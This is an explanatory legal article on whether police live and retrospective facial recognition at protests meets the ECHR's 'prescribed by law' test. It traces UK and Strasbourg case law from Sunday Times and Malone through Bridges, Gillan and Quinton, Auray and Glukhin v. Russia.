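# Police facial recognition at protests and the "prescribed by law" test in Article 11(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights

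## What the Convention says and how live facial recognition works

Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of peaceful assembly, including demonstrations. The Convention is a 1950 treaty that binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom. Under Article 11(2), a state may restrict peaceful assembly only if the restriction is "prescribed by law", serves one of a short list of aims and is necessary in a democratic society. Live facial recognition is software that compares the faces of people passing a camera, in real time, with a list of people the police want to find. London's Metropolitan Police has used it since 2016. Whether its use at a protest is "prescribed by law" is open to question because, as Norfolk and Suffolk Constabularies' *LFR Legal Mandate* states, Britain has no Act of Parliament dedicated to the technology.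 Forces rely instead on common law duties, general statutes on data protection, equality and human rights, a code of practice on surveillance cameras, and their own policies.

### Article 11 and the order of questions

The first paragraph of Article 11 gives everyone "the right to freedom of peaceful assembly" and to freedom of association. The second allows restrictions only if they are "prescribed by law" and "necessary in a democratic society" for one of these aims: national security, public safety, preventing disorder or crime, protecting health or morals, or protecting other people's rights and freedoms. It also permits lawful restrictions on soldiers', police officers' and state officials' own exercise of these rights.

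Courts first ask whether the state has restricted a peaceful assembly. If it has, they ask in turn whether the restriction was prescribed by law, whether it pursued one of the aims listed in Article 11(2), and whether it was necessary in a democratic society.

According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on the case-law of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a digest of judgments on mass protests, Article 11 covers every gathering unless its organisers and participants intend violence, call for it, or otherwise reject the basis of democratic society. A peaceful marcher keeps the protection even if others nearby turn violent, and a march is still an assembly even if nobody notified the authorities. "Restriction" also has a wide meaning, covering measures before, during and after the event, such as a refused permit, an arrest on the way to the rally, dispersal by force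 or a later conviction.

A camera is harder to call a restriction because it stops nobody from marching. The argument that it is one relies on the chilling effect, where people give up lawful expression or assembly for fear of being watched or punished. The Strasbourg court has accepted similar reasoning about prosecutions. In *Nurettin Aldemir and Others v. Turkey* (2007), it found an interference even though the criminal court had acquitted the demonstrators, partly because the prosecution could have discouraged them from attending similar meetings. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) record an example involving cameras. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, stayed away from a republican demonstration at the King's Coronation after the Metropolitan Police announced that it would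 use live facial recognition there. The Commissioner did not dispute that she counted as a victim for Convention purposes, so the judges did not have to decide how strong a deterrent must be to amount to a restriction.

To be "prescribed by law", a measure must be based on a legal rule, and people must be able to find and understand that rule, foresee roughly how officials will use it, and rely on it for protection against arbitrary decisions. Courts have spelled out what these requirements mean in a long line of cases.

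On the third question, a government can usually point to crime or disorder, although the Strasbourg court reads "prevention of disorder" narrowly and sometimes does not believe the stated aim. In *Navalnyy v. Russia* (2018), a case about seven arrests of an opposition leader in two years, it found that the real purpose was to suppress political pluralism. On the last question, necessity, a court weighs the measure's benefits against its harms. The state must show that the measure meets a "pressing social need" and is not merely useful or desirable. It must also give relevant and sufficient reasons and keep the measure proportionate to its aim.

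A court considers whether a measure is justified and proportionate only if the measure first passes the legality test. Holgate and Farbey call legality an "anterior legal question" and say that a measure that fails it violates the right. The wording of Article 11(2) supports this order, since it joins its conditions with "and". A court also has to know what a power is before it can judge whether the power is proportionate, and if officers may use it however they see fit, moderate use one month does not show how they will use it the next. In *Beghal*, a Supreme Court case on questioning at ports, Lord Hughes similarly described legality as a prior test meant to ensure that interference "can be proportionate". A police force therefore cannot justify a system that lacks adequate rules by listing the wanted people it has caught.

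Police use of facial recognition can fail the legality test even when a court does not find it disproportionate, as happened in *Bridges* (2020), a challenge to live facial recognition in South Wales. The cameras may have scanned the claimant's face, but nobody stopped him. The Court of Appeal thought the effect on him was negligible and rejected the argument that the use was disproportionate. South Wales Police still lost on legality because its documents left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where.

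Conversely, a statute that ordered the police to scan every demonstrator in the country and keep the results for ten years might well pass the second question, because everyone could foresee what would happen and no official would have any discretion to abuse, but then fail the fourth. In *Gallagher*, a 2019 Supreme Court case about criminal records, Lord Sumption said that a rule requiring the same action in every case may raise a problem of proportionality, but does not necessarily raise the problem of unconstrained power. He added that "how much discretion is too much" is a matter of degree that only a proportionality test can settle.

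The distinction limits what the 2026 London judgment decided. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public body that intervened in the case, argued that police need a higher justification for using live facial recognition at protests. The judges replied that its concerns might be important but were not about the question before them, because the claimants had challenged only the quality of the rules. The court upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy but did not rule that any particular deployment at a demonstration would be justified.

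### Articles 8 and 10, and who applies the test

Article 10, on freedom of expression, also uses the phrase "prescribed by law", while Article 8, on private and family life, uses "in accordance with the law". The Strasbourg court gives both phrases the same meaning. In the London case, the parties agreed that the two phrases raised the same issue, so one answer would settle the claims under Articles 8, 10 and 11.

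Protest cases tend to involve Articles 8, 10 and 11. The Strasbourg court treats Article 10 as the general rule and Article 11 as the special rule for assemblies, and it often reads Article 11 in the light of Article 10 because people who march are expressing an opinion together. Lawyers nonetheless argue facial recognition cases mostly under Article 8, where the claimant has less to prove. The High Court in *Bridges* held that an ordinary police photograph in a public place does not interfere with private life. It held that live facial recognition does, even if the police discard the data almost at once, because it extracts unique biometric data from each face. Anyone who walks past the camera can make that complaint. A claimant under Article 11 has to show an assembly and a restriction on it, which in practice means evidence of deterrence or of police action against protesters. As a result,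 much of the law on cameras at protests comes from privacy cases, some of which had little to do with protest.

National courts apply the test first. In the United Kingdom, the Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for a public authority to act incompatibly with Convention rights, and a person affected by a police policy can ask the High Court for judicial review. The High Court rules only on whether the policy is lawful, not on its merits. Someone who has exhausted domestic remedies may then apply to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. That court leaves the interpretation of domestic law largely to national judges but decides for itself whether the result complies with the Convention.

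### A live deployment from start to finish

Under the Metropolitan Police policy that the High Court examined, in force since September 2024, an officer who wants to deploy live facial recognition applies in writing for a given place and time, and an authorising officer approves or refuses. The policy permits three kinds of use: policing a hotspot for crime or missing persons, protecting a public event or critical national infrastructure, and finding a person at a location identified by specific intelligence. Under the College of Policing's national guidance, *Live facial recognition*, the authorising officer should hold at least the rank of superintendent, or inspector if the matter is urgent.

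Officers also decide whose faces the system will look for by assembling a watchlist of images for each deployment. The software turns each image into a biometric template, a string of numbers that represents the features of the face. A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission analysed 130 London deployments between September 2024 and May 2025 and found an average watchlist size of 15,537. The cameras scanned about 1.7 million people over the same deployments.

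Police have usually mounted the cameras on vans. According to Computer Weekly, the Metropolitan Police planned to put fixed cameras on lampposts and other street furniture across the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, after a six-month pilot in Croydon. The force planned to switch them on only during deployments. Each camera covers a "zone of recognition", the area in which it can produce reliable images of faces. As people walk through, the software detects each face, makes a template from it and compares that template with those on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and a higher score means a closer resemblance.

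The threshold is the similarity score above which the system alerts an officer. The Metropolitan Police has set it at 0.64 since July 2024, up from 0.6 in earlier years. A higher threshold produces fewer alerts on the wrong people, but the system also misses more of the people police are looking for.

After an alert, a trained officer compares the two images and judges whether they show the same person and whether to approach. Under London's policy, officers must not stop someone automatically because of an alert, although they are generally expected to speak to the person. An alert alone should not be grounds for arrest, search or detention. The UK government's *IE Facial Recognition Policy* distinguishes a "true alert", which is based on comparing the images, from a "confirmed true alert", which is based on what officers learn after engaging with the person.

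Shaun Thompson, the other claimant in the London case, was the subject of a false alert, an alert on someone who is not the person on the watchlist. In February 2024 he walked past cameras near London Bridge and the system matched him with his brother, who closely resembled him and was wanted on a court warrant. The officers doubted that they had the right man but chose to question him anyway. They made him prove who he was and chose to threaten him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. The questioning continued until a picture of his passport on his phone confirmed his identity.

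If a person does not trigger an alert, the system immediately deletes their template and blurs their face on the officers' screens. Officers have no discretion over this step. The police delete the watchlist within 24 hours and, with some exceptions, the video footage within 31 days.

The "prescribed by law" test applies mainly to the choices people make around the comparison of templates, because those choices can depend on an official's will. It has little bearing on the comparison, which runs in the same way for each passer-by. In the London case, the parties sorted the main choices into "why" (the purpose of a deployment), "who" (the people on the watchlist) and "where" (the location). Setting the threshold and responding to an alert also involve choices, but these are harder to specify in a rule written in advance.

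### Retrospective and covert use

In retrospective facial recognition, an officer starts with a stored picture of one person, such as a frame from CCTV or a phone video of a march, and the software searches a database for that face. Under the Metropolitan Police's *MPS RFR Policy Document*, the only standing database for these searches is made up of custody photographs, but a superintendent can approve a temporary collection of images for a particular investigation. The system ranks possible matches, and a trained user decides whether any of them is good enough to pass on. The force has also announced a six-month trial of "operator initiated" recognition, in which an officer photographs a particular person and searches for the face on the spot.

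Live recognition scans a whole crowd to find the few people on a list, and officers can act on an alert while the march is still going on. A retrospective search can identify a protester who was on no list, weeks after the march. Both can harm freedom of assembly. The Council of Europe's *Privacy and data protection* notes that the European Court of Human Rights sees a greater need for safeguards when police use live recognition, with reference to *Glukhin v. Russia*, the 2023 judgment on the use of facial recognition against a peaceful protester.

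Both the London policy and the national guidance on live facial recognition cover only overt use. In London, the police should normally announce a deployment in advance on their website or social media, and must mark the site with signs or an equivalent so that people nearby can recognise what is happening. A person who sees the sign in time can turn back to avoid being scanned, but the demonstration may then lose a participant. Covert surveillance falls under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, and the College of Policing warns commanders that even an openly deployed camera system can become covert surveillance. The Metropolitan Police's prepared answer to whether British police use live facial recognition covertly is that policing "does not comment on any potential use of covert policing tactics".

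## The parts of the "prescribed by law" test

The European Court of Human Rights first explained what "prescribed by law" requires in *Sunday Times v. the United Kingdom* (1979). The newspaper planned an article about thalidomide, a drug that had caused severe birth defects, while the affected families were still in a legal dispute with its distributor. The English courts banned the article as a contempt of court. Contempt was then part of the common law, which judges develop case by case. The European Court accepted that the ban was prescribed by law, but a narrow majority found it unnecessary in a democratic society.

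Three parts of the test come from that judgment: a basis in domestic law, accessibility and foreseeability. *Malone v. the United Kingdom* (1984), a European Court of Human Rights case about telephone tapping, spelled out the fourth, protection against arbitrary interference by officials.

### A basis in domestic law

The European Court of Human Rights reads "law" broadly, to include unwritten law, such as English common law, and rules of lower rank than a statute. In *Hewitt and Harman v United Kingdom*, the European Commission of Human Rights, which used to examine cases before they reached the court, took the view that the quality of a law matters more than its form. A local order can be enough. The court's guide to its protest cases gives the example of *Eckert v. France* (2024), where a prefect had banned demonstrations in one area on one day after calls for "gilets jaunes" protests.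 The court accepted the order, read with the criminal code, because it clearly defined the time and place of the ban.

A state fails at this step if it has no rule about the measure. In *Djavit An v. Turkey* (2003), a Turkish Cypriot wanted to attend meetings with Greek Cypriots across the line that divides Cyprus. The authorities in the north refused him permits to cross, but no law regulated how they issued permits. The refusals therefore violated Article 11, whatever the reasons for them.

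Whether official guidance counts as "law" is harder to settle. In *Malone*, British police intercepted telephone calls under warrants that the Home Secretary signed, following detailed procedures that the government had described in published reports. The Strasbourg judges accepted that the procedures kept the number of warrants fairly low and that tapping was lawful under English law. But they could not tell which of the procedures were legal rules and which the government could change at will. For example, the procedures allowed warrants only for "serious crime", but the government had twice widened the meaning of that phrase without going to Parliament. The United Kingdom lost because of this uncertainty, not because it had misused the power.

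A Hungarian case raised the same problem in 2020. Magyar Kétfarkú Kutya Párt, a satirical political party, had created a mobile app that let voters anonymously publish photographs of their ballot papers in a referendum on migration. The party also encouraged them to spoil their ballots. The National Election Commission fined the party, relying partly on its own guidelines, under which photographing a ballot breached electoral principles. Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, upheld a fine but found the guidelines irrelevant because they weren't binding. The Grand Chamber, the panel of 17 judges that hears the Strasbourg court's most important cases, found that the guidelines had not made the fine foreseeable.

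Both judgments leave room for a police policy to form part of the "law". The Court said in *Malone* that detailed procedures do not have to appear in the substantive law, and the Grand Chamber repeated the point in the Hungarian case. Whether a policy counts seems to depend on whether officials have to follow it and whether a person can hold them to it. A policy that a force may set aside or rewrite at will informs the public about current practice but does little to restrain the officers who use the power.

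### Accessibility

A law is accessible if the people it affects can find it and get an adequate idea of which rules apply to them. Publishing the law is normally enough. Difficulties arise when the general rule is public but the decision to bring it into effect is secret, as in *Gillan and Quinton v. the United Kingdom* (European Court of Human Rights, 2010).

Under section 44 of the Terrorism Act 2000, a senior police officer could authorise constables to stop and search anyone within a chosen area without suspicion. In 2003 police used the power to search Kevin Gillan, a student, and Pennie Quinton, a journalist, near a protest against an arms fair in London. The Act and the code of practice on searches were public, but nobody outside government could find out whether an authorisation was in force where they were standing. Gillan and Quinton argued that this made the law inaccessible, and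 that publishing authorisations would have increased their deterrent effect. The government replied that terrorists could infer from a list of protected places which places were unprotected.

The court did not settle that argument, because it found against the United Kingdom on other grounds. The argument matters for live facial recognition because the police can publish the rules for compiling a watchlist without publishing the names on it. *Malone* suggests that the court would accept this in principle, because the judges there wanted public rules about when the police could tap a telephone but did not ask for a public list of the telephones.

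### Two meanings of foreseeability

When a law tells people how to behave, foreseeability means that a person can work out, with a lawyer's help if necessary, what the law forbids and what is likely to happen to anyone who breaks it. The Court held in *Sunday Times* that a rule must be "formulated with sufficient precision to enable the citizen to regulate his conduct".

In *Hashman and Harrup v. the United Kingdom* (1999), two protesters against fox hunting had disrupted a hunt by blowing a horn and shouting at the hounds. An English court found that they had not breached the peace, but still ordered them to be of good behaviour for a year or forfeit £100. English law defined bad behaviour as conduct that most of their fellow citizens would consider wrong. The Strasbourg court held that the order was not prescribed by law because this definition gave the pair no real indication of what to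 avoid.

In *Mkrtchyan v. Armenia* (2007), the authorities had fined a man for taking part in a street procession under a code inherited from the Soviet Union, but no Armenian provision made clear whether the old Soviet rules were still in force. The rule applied to the Hungarian party was in force but extremely vague: people had to exercise their rights "in accordance with their purpose". Hungary's Constitutional Court had observed that the statute gave no criteria for deciding when someone had broken this rule. The Election Commission thought that the application endangered the secrecy of the vote and the fairness of the referendum. The Kúria disagreed on both points but still upheld a fine.

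Other laws give powers to officials and impose no duties on the public. In *Malone*, the British government argued that foreseeability had little relevance to such laws, because a person whose telephone the police are tapping has no rule to obey. In its view, the main question was whether the tapping was lawful under English law. The judges agreed that a suspect need not be able to predict when the police will listen, since he could then change his behaviour to avoid them. But they required more than lawfulness under English law. The law had to give the public an adequate indication of the circumstances in which the police could intercept calls and the conditions they had to meet. Foreseeability in this sense limits officials, because a power they exercise in secret is easy to use arbitrarily.

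A protester challenging live facial recognition will rely mainly on foreseeability as a limit on police power. The technology does not require protesters to do or avoid anything, so asking whether they could foresee the consequences of their conduct is of little use. They can, however, ask for public rules on whose faces the police may look for, at which events they may do so, and what they may do after an alert.

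Foreseeability still matters as guidance for the public. If police may put someone on a watchlist because of what they did at an earlier protest, people need to know what kind of conduct can have that result. Otherwise they may avoid lawful activities, as a cautious person would have done under the good-behaviour order in *Hashman and Harrup*.

A notice near a camera also allows people to adjust their conduct, if only by turning back. The court treated this kind of choice as important in *Gillan and Quinton*, when it rejected the government's comparison of section 44 searches with airport searches. Air travellers know that a search is coming, can leave things at home and can walk away, whereas the police could use section 44 against anyone in an authorised area without warning. Signs around a camera van make live facial recognition more like an airport search, but a demonstrator who turns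 back gives up taking part in the protest, which Article 11 protects.

### Limits on official discretion

A published statute can be clear about who holds a power and still leave that person free to use it at will. *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000) concerned a man whom the Romanian intelligence service had wrongly recorded in its files as a former member of a far-right movement. Romanian law allowed the service to gather and archive information affecting national security, but did not define what kinds of information it could record, about whom, in what circumstances or by what procedure. Nor did the law limit how old the information could be or how long the service could keep it. The Grand Chamber found that the law did not indicate the scope of the service's discretion clearly enough.

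Under *Rotaru* and similar cases, the law may not give the executive an "unfettered power" in matters affecting fundamental rights. It must indicate how far the discretion extends and how officials are to exercise it. The court applied this principle to policing in *Gillan and Quinton*. In the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, Lord Bingham had identified eleven constraints on the section 44 power and found them sufficient. But the Strasbourg court concluded that the government had not shown the safeguards to be a "real curb".

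They began with the authorisation. A senior officer had to consider it "expedient" for preventing terrorism, which means only that it would be helpful. The officer did not have to consider it necessary, so did not have to assess whether it was proportionate. A minister had to confirm the authorisation within 48 hours but could not change the area it covered, and it appeared that no minister had ever refused one or cut one short. Each authorisation could cover a force's entire territory and lasted up to 28 days, but the police could renew it. The Metropolitan Police had continuously renewed one for the whole of Greater London since the power first became available.

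The judges were even more concerned about the discretion given to the individual constable. A constable did not need reasonable suspicion, or any suspicion, and could act on a "hunch". The only condition was that the search be for articles that could be used in connection with terrorism, which include many things people ordinarily carry. The code of practice gave detailed instructions on explaining, recording and conducting the search, but it did not restrict the decision to stop a particular person.

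The later checks were weak too. Lord Carlile, the Independent Reviewer of the legislation, wrote year after year that the police could use section 44 less, but he had no power to cancel an authorisation. A person could sue or seek judicial review, but because the constable did not have to show grounds for suspicion, proving that a search was improper would be difficult or impossible.

The court also looked at how the police had used the power. Recorded searches rose from 33,177 in 2004/5 to 117,278 in 2007/8. Lord Carlile reported in 2009 that none of the many thousands of searches had led to a conviction for a terrorism offence. He had evidence that officers had stopped people who obviously could not be terrorists, and there were accounts of officers searching white people only to balance the statistics. The judges treated these facts as evidence that the limits on the power did not work,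 so the facts were relevant before the court reached the question of proportionality. Records of who ends up on watchlists and where the cameras go could provide similar evidence in a case about facial recognition.

The judges thought the power was so broad that police might use it to discriminate against black and Asian people or misuse it against demonstrators. They found a violation of Article 8 and did not think it necessary to examine the complaints under Articles 10 and 11, so the judgment contains no ruling on protests. Its reasoning still applies easily to camera systems. Rules on signs, data deletion and what officers do after an alert resemble the code of practice in *Gillan and Quinton*, and cannot make up for a lack of rules on whom the police look for and where. But a court might allow more discretion for a scan that stops nobody, because the power in *Gillan and Quinton* let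 a constable physically search people, who faced prosecution if they refused.

### Protest cases decided on legality

The European Court of Human Rights has often found that laws on demonstrations give officials too much discretion. *Case of Lashmankin and Others v. Russia* (2017) concerned a law that allowed officials to propose a different place, time or manner for a public event. According to *Protest as you like it* (Simons, 2017), a commentary by a lawyer at the Open Society Justice Initiative, the case joined 15 applications from different parts of Russia and the judges were unanimous. They held that the law lacked effective safeguards against arbitrary and discriminatory use of this power, and also found a violation of the right to an effective remedy.

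In *Navalnyy v. Russia* (2018), the Grand Chamber objected to Russia's notification rules as well as to the political purpose behind the arrests. The law allowed a broad interpretation of which gatherings required notification, and the authorities could enforce the requirement by immediate arrest. The European Court of Human Rights' guide groups this case with *Gafgaz Mammadov v. Azerbaijan* (2015), in which the court expressed "serious concerns" about legislation that officials could abuse to ban or stop an assembly or change its route.

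These cases, like most newer ones, are about decisions to prevent, move or break up an assembly. The three judgments from July to September 2026 that the European Court of Human Rights selected for its *Mass protests* (2026) page, for example, concern bans, fines and other sanctions. A camera, by contrast, is a tool that officers use while an assembly goes ahead. The closest precedent on the legality of such a tool is *Auray v. France* (February 2024), which is about kettling, the containment of a crowd behind a police cordon.

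The events took place in Lyon in October 2010, during protests against a pension reform. Polymenopoulou (2024), in *Triumph or pyrrhic victory for the freedom to protest*, describes how some people among the demonstrators threw objects at the police and damaged property. The police told the organisers to move the march to another square and closed every way in and out of Place Bellecour. About 300 people stayed inside. Officers let around a hundred leave at about half past three because they did not consider them troublemakers. Others, including the twelve applicants, had to wait until later in the afternoon.

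International Business Times' *Rights Court Faults France For Kettling At 2010 Demo* reports that the Strasbourg court accepted that there were good reasons for the cordon, but found violations of freedom of movement, expression and assembly because French law did not regulate the tactic. The government relied on a general provision that gives the state a duty to maintain security and public order. France's Constitutional Council had upheld that provision because it merely recognised the state's general mission and was not meant to determine which techniques the police use. The provision was therefore a poor defence in Strasbourg, where France needed a law that determined when police could use the technique.

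The parallel between kettling and live facial recognition is strong where a force can rely only on a general duty to prevent crime. In both cases the police have a plausible aim, the tactic affects peaceful and violent people alike, and the officer in charge decides when to use it. The parallel is weaker where a force has published a detailed policy. France adopted a national framework for policing demonstrations, including conditions for kettling, in 2020, ten years after the police kettled people in Place Bellecour.

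Polymenopoulou criticises the judgment for stopping at legality. Having found the law too imprecise, the court did not decide whether it was necessary to confine the crowd, or whether a state may do so under a clear law. France could now repeat the tactic under written rules, and the protesters would have to litigate again. The criticism is fair, since the court can give more practical guidance when it reaches necessity. In *Bogay and Others v. Ukraine* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police could inspect people at a demonstration to keep it peaceful, but held that the applicants' arrest and detention were disproportionate because the police had not considered less restrictive alternatives. A ruling on legality does have one advantage for protesters, because they only have to show that the law gave the police too much discretion, not that the police made the wrong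 decision on the day.

### Safeguards for secret surveillance

Since the targets of secret surveillance cannot predict it, the court has developed a list of safeguards that the law must contain instead. It set out the basic list in *Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006), about a German intelligence agency that searched international telecommunications for certain keywords. The law should specify:

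- the offences that may lead to interception
- the categories of people whose communications the authorities may intercept
- a limit on how long interception may last
- the procedure for examining, using and storing the data
- the precautions for passing the data to others
- the circumstances in which the authorities may or must erase the data.

German law met these conditions and the applicants lost.

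In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the Grand Chamber also examined who authorises surveillance, who supervises it, whether people learn about it afterwards and whether they have a remedy. Russian law required the security services to obtain a judge's permission to tap a telephone. But it also required mobile operators to install equipment that gave the services direct access to all calls, and the services did not have to show the operators the permission. The services could therefore easily bypass the judge without anyone noticing, so the requirement for permission was not a sufficient safeguard.

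*Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) adapted the list to bulk interception, in which an agency collects huge numbers of communications and searches them for the few it wants. The Grand Chamber observed that a list of offences and categories of people does not fit a system that starts without a suspect. It asked instead whether domestic law defines:

- the grounds for authorising bulk interception
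- the circumstances in which the authorities may intercept an individual's communications
- the procedure for granting authorisation
- the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material
- the precautions for passing the material to others
- the limits on interception and storage, and the rules on erasing material
- supervision by an independent authority with power to deal with breaches
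- independent review after the event.

The United Kingdom failed partly because a minister, not an independent body, authorised the interception. The agencies also did not have to describe the categories of their search terms when applying for a warrant, and their staff could search for an identifiable person without prior internal approval. Live facial recognition works in a similar way, with a watchlist in place of search terms, which suggests that the law should control who can add a face to the watchlist as well as who can turn on the cameras.

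The court designed these safeguards for measures that the target is unlikely to discover. Police usually announce live facial recognition, but a marcher who sees the sign still does not know who is on the watchlist or why. This partial secrecy only partly justifies requiring every safeguard. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the court had to decide what to require of facial recognition specifically.

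The list also makes legality harder to separate from necessity. In *Big Brother Watch*, the Grand Chamber examined the two together because it could not judge whether a surveillance system was necessary without knowing whether its safeguards prevented abuse. The Court had already said in *Malone* that secret surveillance is necessary in a democratic society only if the system contains adequate guarantees. A state can therefore lose on either ground if a safeguard is missing.

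### How precise the law must be

According to *Gillan and Quinton*, how precise a law must be depends considerably on its content, the field it covers, and the number and status of the people it is addressed to. A rule for a regulated profession can be more technical than a rule for everyone who uses a street.

The law must also be more precise when the interference is more serious. In *Kruslin v. France* (1990), the court said that telephone tapping is such a serious interference that it needs a particularly precise law, especially as the available technology keeps getting more sophisticated. In *Uzun v. Germany* (2010), the police had attached a satellite tracking device to a car. The court did not apply the full set of telephone-tapping safeguards and accepted more general protection against arbitrary use, because a record of someone's movements in public reveals less about them than their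 conversations do.

How precisely a law must be written can depend on the context. States have more room in matters of national security. In *Leander v. Sweden* (1987), the court held that a man vetted for a sensitive job could not expect to foresee exactly what checks the authorities would make. The court allows less room when a state restricts political expression. In the Hungarian ballot case, the Grand Chamber said that restrictions on a party's speech around a vote call for "rigorous supervision", including of the law's foreseeability.

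Live facial recognition at a protest observes people in public, like the tracking device in *Uzun*, which favours a less strict standard. But it also extracts biometric data from everyone in view, and at a demonstration those people are expressing political opinions. The Hungarian case supports a stricter standard at a march than in a shopping street, even though the equipment is the same. This is an argument by analogy, because the Grand Chamber's judgment concerned a political party during a referendum campaign, not surveillance.

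### Whether the test is too elastic

A weakness of the test is that its own key terms, "adequate", "reasonable" and "sufficient", change meaning with the subject, even though it requires states to write laws with foreseeable effects. A police lawyer may read all of these judgments and still be unsure whether a draft policy is precise enough.

Disagreement among judges supports this objection. In *Gillan and Quinton*, the House of Lords and the Strasbourg court considered the same eleven constraints, and each unanimously reached the opposite conclusion from the other. In the Hungarian case, the Strasbourg court's original chamber found a violation because the fine served no legitimate aim, so it did not decide whether the fine was prescribed by law. The Grand Chamber then decided the case on legality alone, and a dissenting judge thought the party could have foreseen the authorities' reaction.

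The court has accepted since the *Sunday Times* judgment that absolute certainty is impossible, and that trying to achieve it would make the law too rigid to keep up with changing circumstances. If the court demanded complete precision, a legislature would have to amend its statute every time the police bought a new version of their facial recognition software. Many laws therefore contain vague terms that courts clarify through practice. The Grand Chamber added in the Hungarian case that a law is not unforeseeable merely because it has more than one possible interpretation, and that every rule has to be applied for a first time.

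The court's warning about rigidity is a more convincing defence of vague wording in rules of conduct than in police powers. A court can clarify a slightly vague rule of conduct in the first few cases, and everyone can then follow it. But officers must interpret a vague power each time they use it, and most of those decisions never reach a judge. Someone whose face is scanned without triggering an alert has little reason to sue and may not know that it happened. For such powers, the court's insistence on safeguards is a better answer to concerns about vagueness, because flexible wording is easier to defend if someone independent checks how officials use it.

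The outcomes are also more predictable than the wording suggests. France lost in *Auray*, where it relied on a general duty to keep order, and won in *Eckert*, where it relied on an order that named the area and the day. Russia lost in *Lashmankin* because its officials could change the place or time of an event without effective safeguards. A police force can see which of these examples its own policy resembles without knowing exactly where the minimum lies. Outcomes are least certain for policies in between, which set several conditions but define one so broadly that almost any person or place could meet it.

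## Glukhin v. Russia, the Strasbourg judgment on facial recognition

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), decided on 4 July, was the first judgment by any international court on police use of facial recognition. Seven judges unanimously held that Russia had violated a peaceful protester's right to private life by using the technology to identify and find him, and his freedom of expression by convicting him. They strongly doubted that Russian law was precise enough, but they found both violations because Russia's actions were not necessary in a democratic society, and left the question of legality open.

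### The protest and the arrest

In August 2019, the Russian authorities arrested the activist Konstantin Kotov and charged him with repeatedly breaching the rules on public events. On 23 August, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Kotov. The figure held a banner saying that Kotov faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests.

The anti-extremism unit of the underground police found a photograph of the protest while monitoring the internet. It took screenshots from a public channel on Telegram, a messaging app, and obtained CCTV recordings from two stations. In a report of 26 August, police stated that they had identified the man in the pictures as Glukhin and established his home address through "operational-search activities". According to Glukhin, officers went to his home at about 10 a.m. on 30 August, did not find him there,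 and arrested him at an underground station an hour later. He said they told him that facial recognition cameras had identified him.

Under Russian law, a solo demonstrator had to notify the authorities in advance only when using a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow court decided that the cardboard figure was such an object because it had a prop. It fined Glukhin 20,000 roubles (about €283), the maximum for the offence. The appeal court considered it irrelevant that the protest was peaceful, because his offence was the failure to give notice.

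### Proving a search that left no record

Glukhin alleged that the police had used facial recognition on him twice, first retrospectively to identify him from pictures on Telegram, and then live to find him in the Moscow underground a few days later. Moscow had more than 3,000 cameras with live facial recognition by September 2017, and the underground began to get them in spring 2018. No document showed that the police had used the technology on Glukhin, but Russian law did not require them to record its use or to give the person concerned access to any record.

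Nothing in the pictures revealed Glukhin's name, yet the police identified him in less than two days and did not explain how. The Russian courts summarily dismissed his complaints about the police's methods. When the Strasbourg court asked the Russian government specifically about facial recognition, the government neither denied using it nor offered another explanation.

The judges also took account of a 2022 report by OVD-Info, a Russian human rights media project, on how police traced protesters after protests. According to the report, police rarely mentioned facial recognition in their files and instead referred to "operational-search activities", as in Glukhin's case, or wrote that an officer had "identified" someone in a video.

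The judges had less evidence that the police had used live facial recognition. They relied on Glukhin's account of what the officers had told him and on the government's own legal argument. The government had cited Decree no. 410, on transport security, which required certain underground stations to have video systems capable of identifying "target persons", and the judges read this as an implicit admission that live recognition had been used.

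The inference about the retrospective search is reasonable. An informant could have named Glukhin within two days, but only the police knew how they had identified him, so the Court could fairly hold the lack of an explanation against the government. The inference about live recognition is weaker, because the government had also said that Glukhin was not on any list of wanted persons. The police may have put him on a separate watchlist, but the judges did not discuss this.

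Palmiotto and Menéndez González (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*, welcome the lighter burden of proof as an important achievement, since police secrecy makes direct evidence hard to get. The lighter burden should help most with retrospective searches, because police do not post signs about them. However, the judges limited their inference to "the particular circumstances of the case", which included the government's decision to stop communicating with the court in March 2022. OVD-Info (2023) still expects the ruling to affect similar complaints.

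### The conviction and the technology

Glukhin complained that his conviction violated Articles 10 and 11. The court examined the complaint under Article 10 alone, taking account of principles from its assembly cases. It noted that Russian law gave no criteria for what counted as a "quickly (de)assembled object" and that the higher courts had not clarified the term. The court therefore had "reason to doubt" that the rule was foreseeable, but it did not decide the point because it found the conviction unnecessary. Glukhin had protested peacefully and obstructed nobody, and the Russian courts had considered only the need to punish unlawful conduct.

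The judges dealt with facial recognition under Article 8. They rejected the government's reliance on the Operational-Search Activities Act because it covered only criminal offences and Glukhin's offence was administrative. But they accepted that there was a basis in domestic law, because the Code of Administrative Offences and the Police Act allowed the police to collect evidence, including personal data, and Decree no. 410 provided for the cameras and gave the police access to them. A state can apparently satisfy the first part of the "prescribed by law" test with general investigative powers and a decree about equipment.

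The quality of the law was a bigger problem. The judges considered it "essential" to have detailed rules on the scope and application of facial recognition, and strong safeguards against abuse and arbitrariness. They saw an even greater need for safeguards when police use it live. Russian law allowed officials to process biometric data "in connection with the administration of justice", which appeared to cover any court proceedings at all. The government had not cited any ruling or practice that narrowed this phrase. The judges found no limits on:

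- the situations in which police could use facial recognition
- the purposes for which they could use it
- the categories of people they could target
- the processing of sensitive personal data.

The judges also noted that the government had not pointed to any procedural safeguards, such as supervision, remedies, or procedures for authorising the use of facial recognition and for examining, using and storing the data.

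These requirements resemble the safeguards in the secret surveillance cases, but the judges stated them more briefly. The judges did not say whether the rules must be in a statute, who should authorise a deployment or how independent that person must be. They also did not include accuracy in the requirements, although they had quoted Council of Europe guidelines that recommend legal rules on it.

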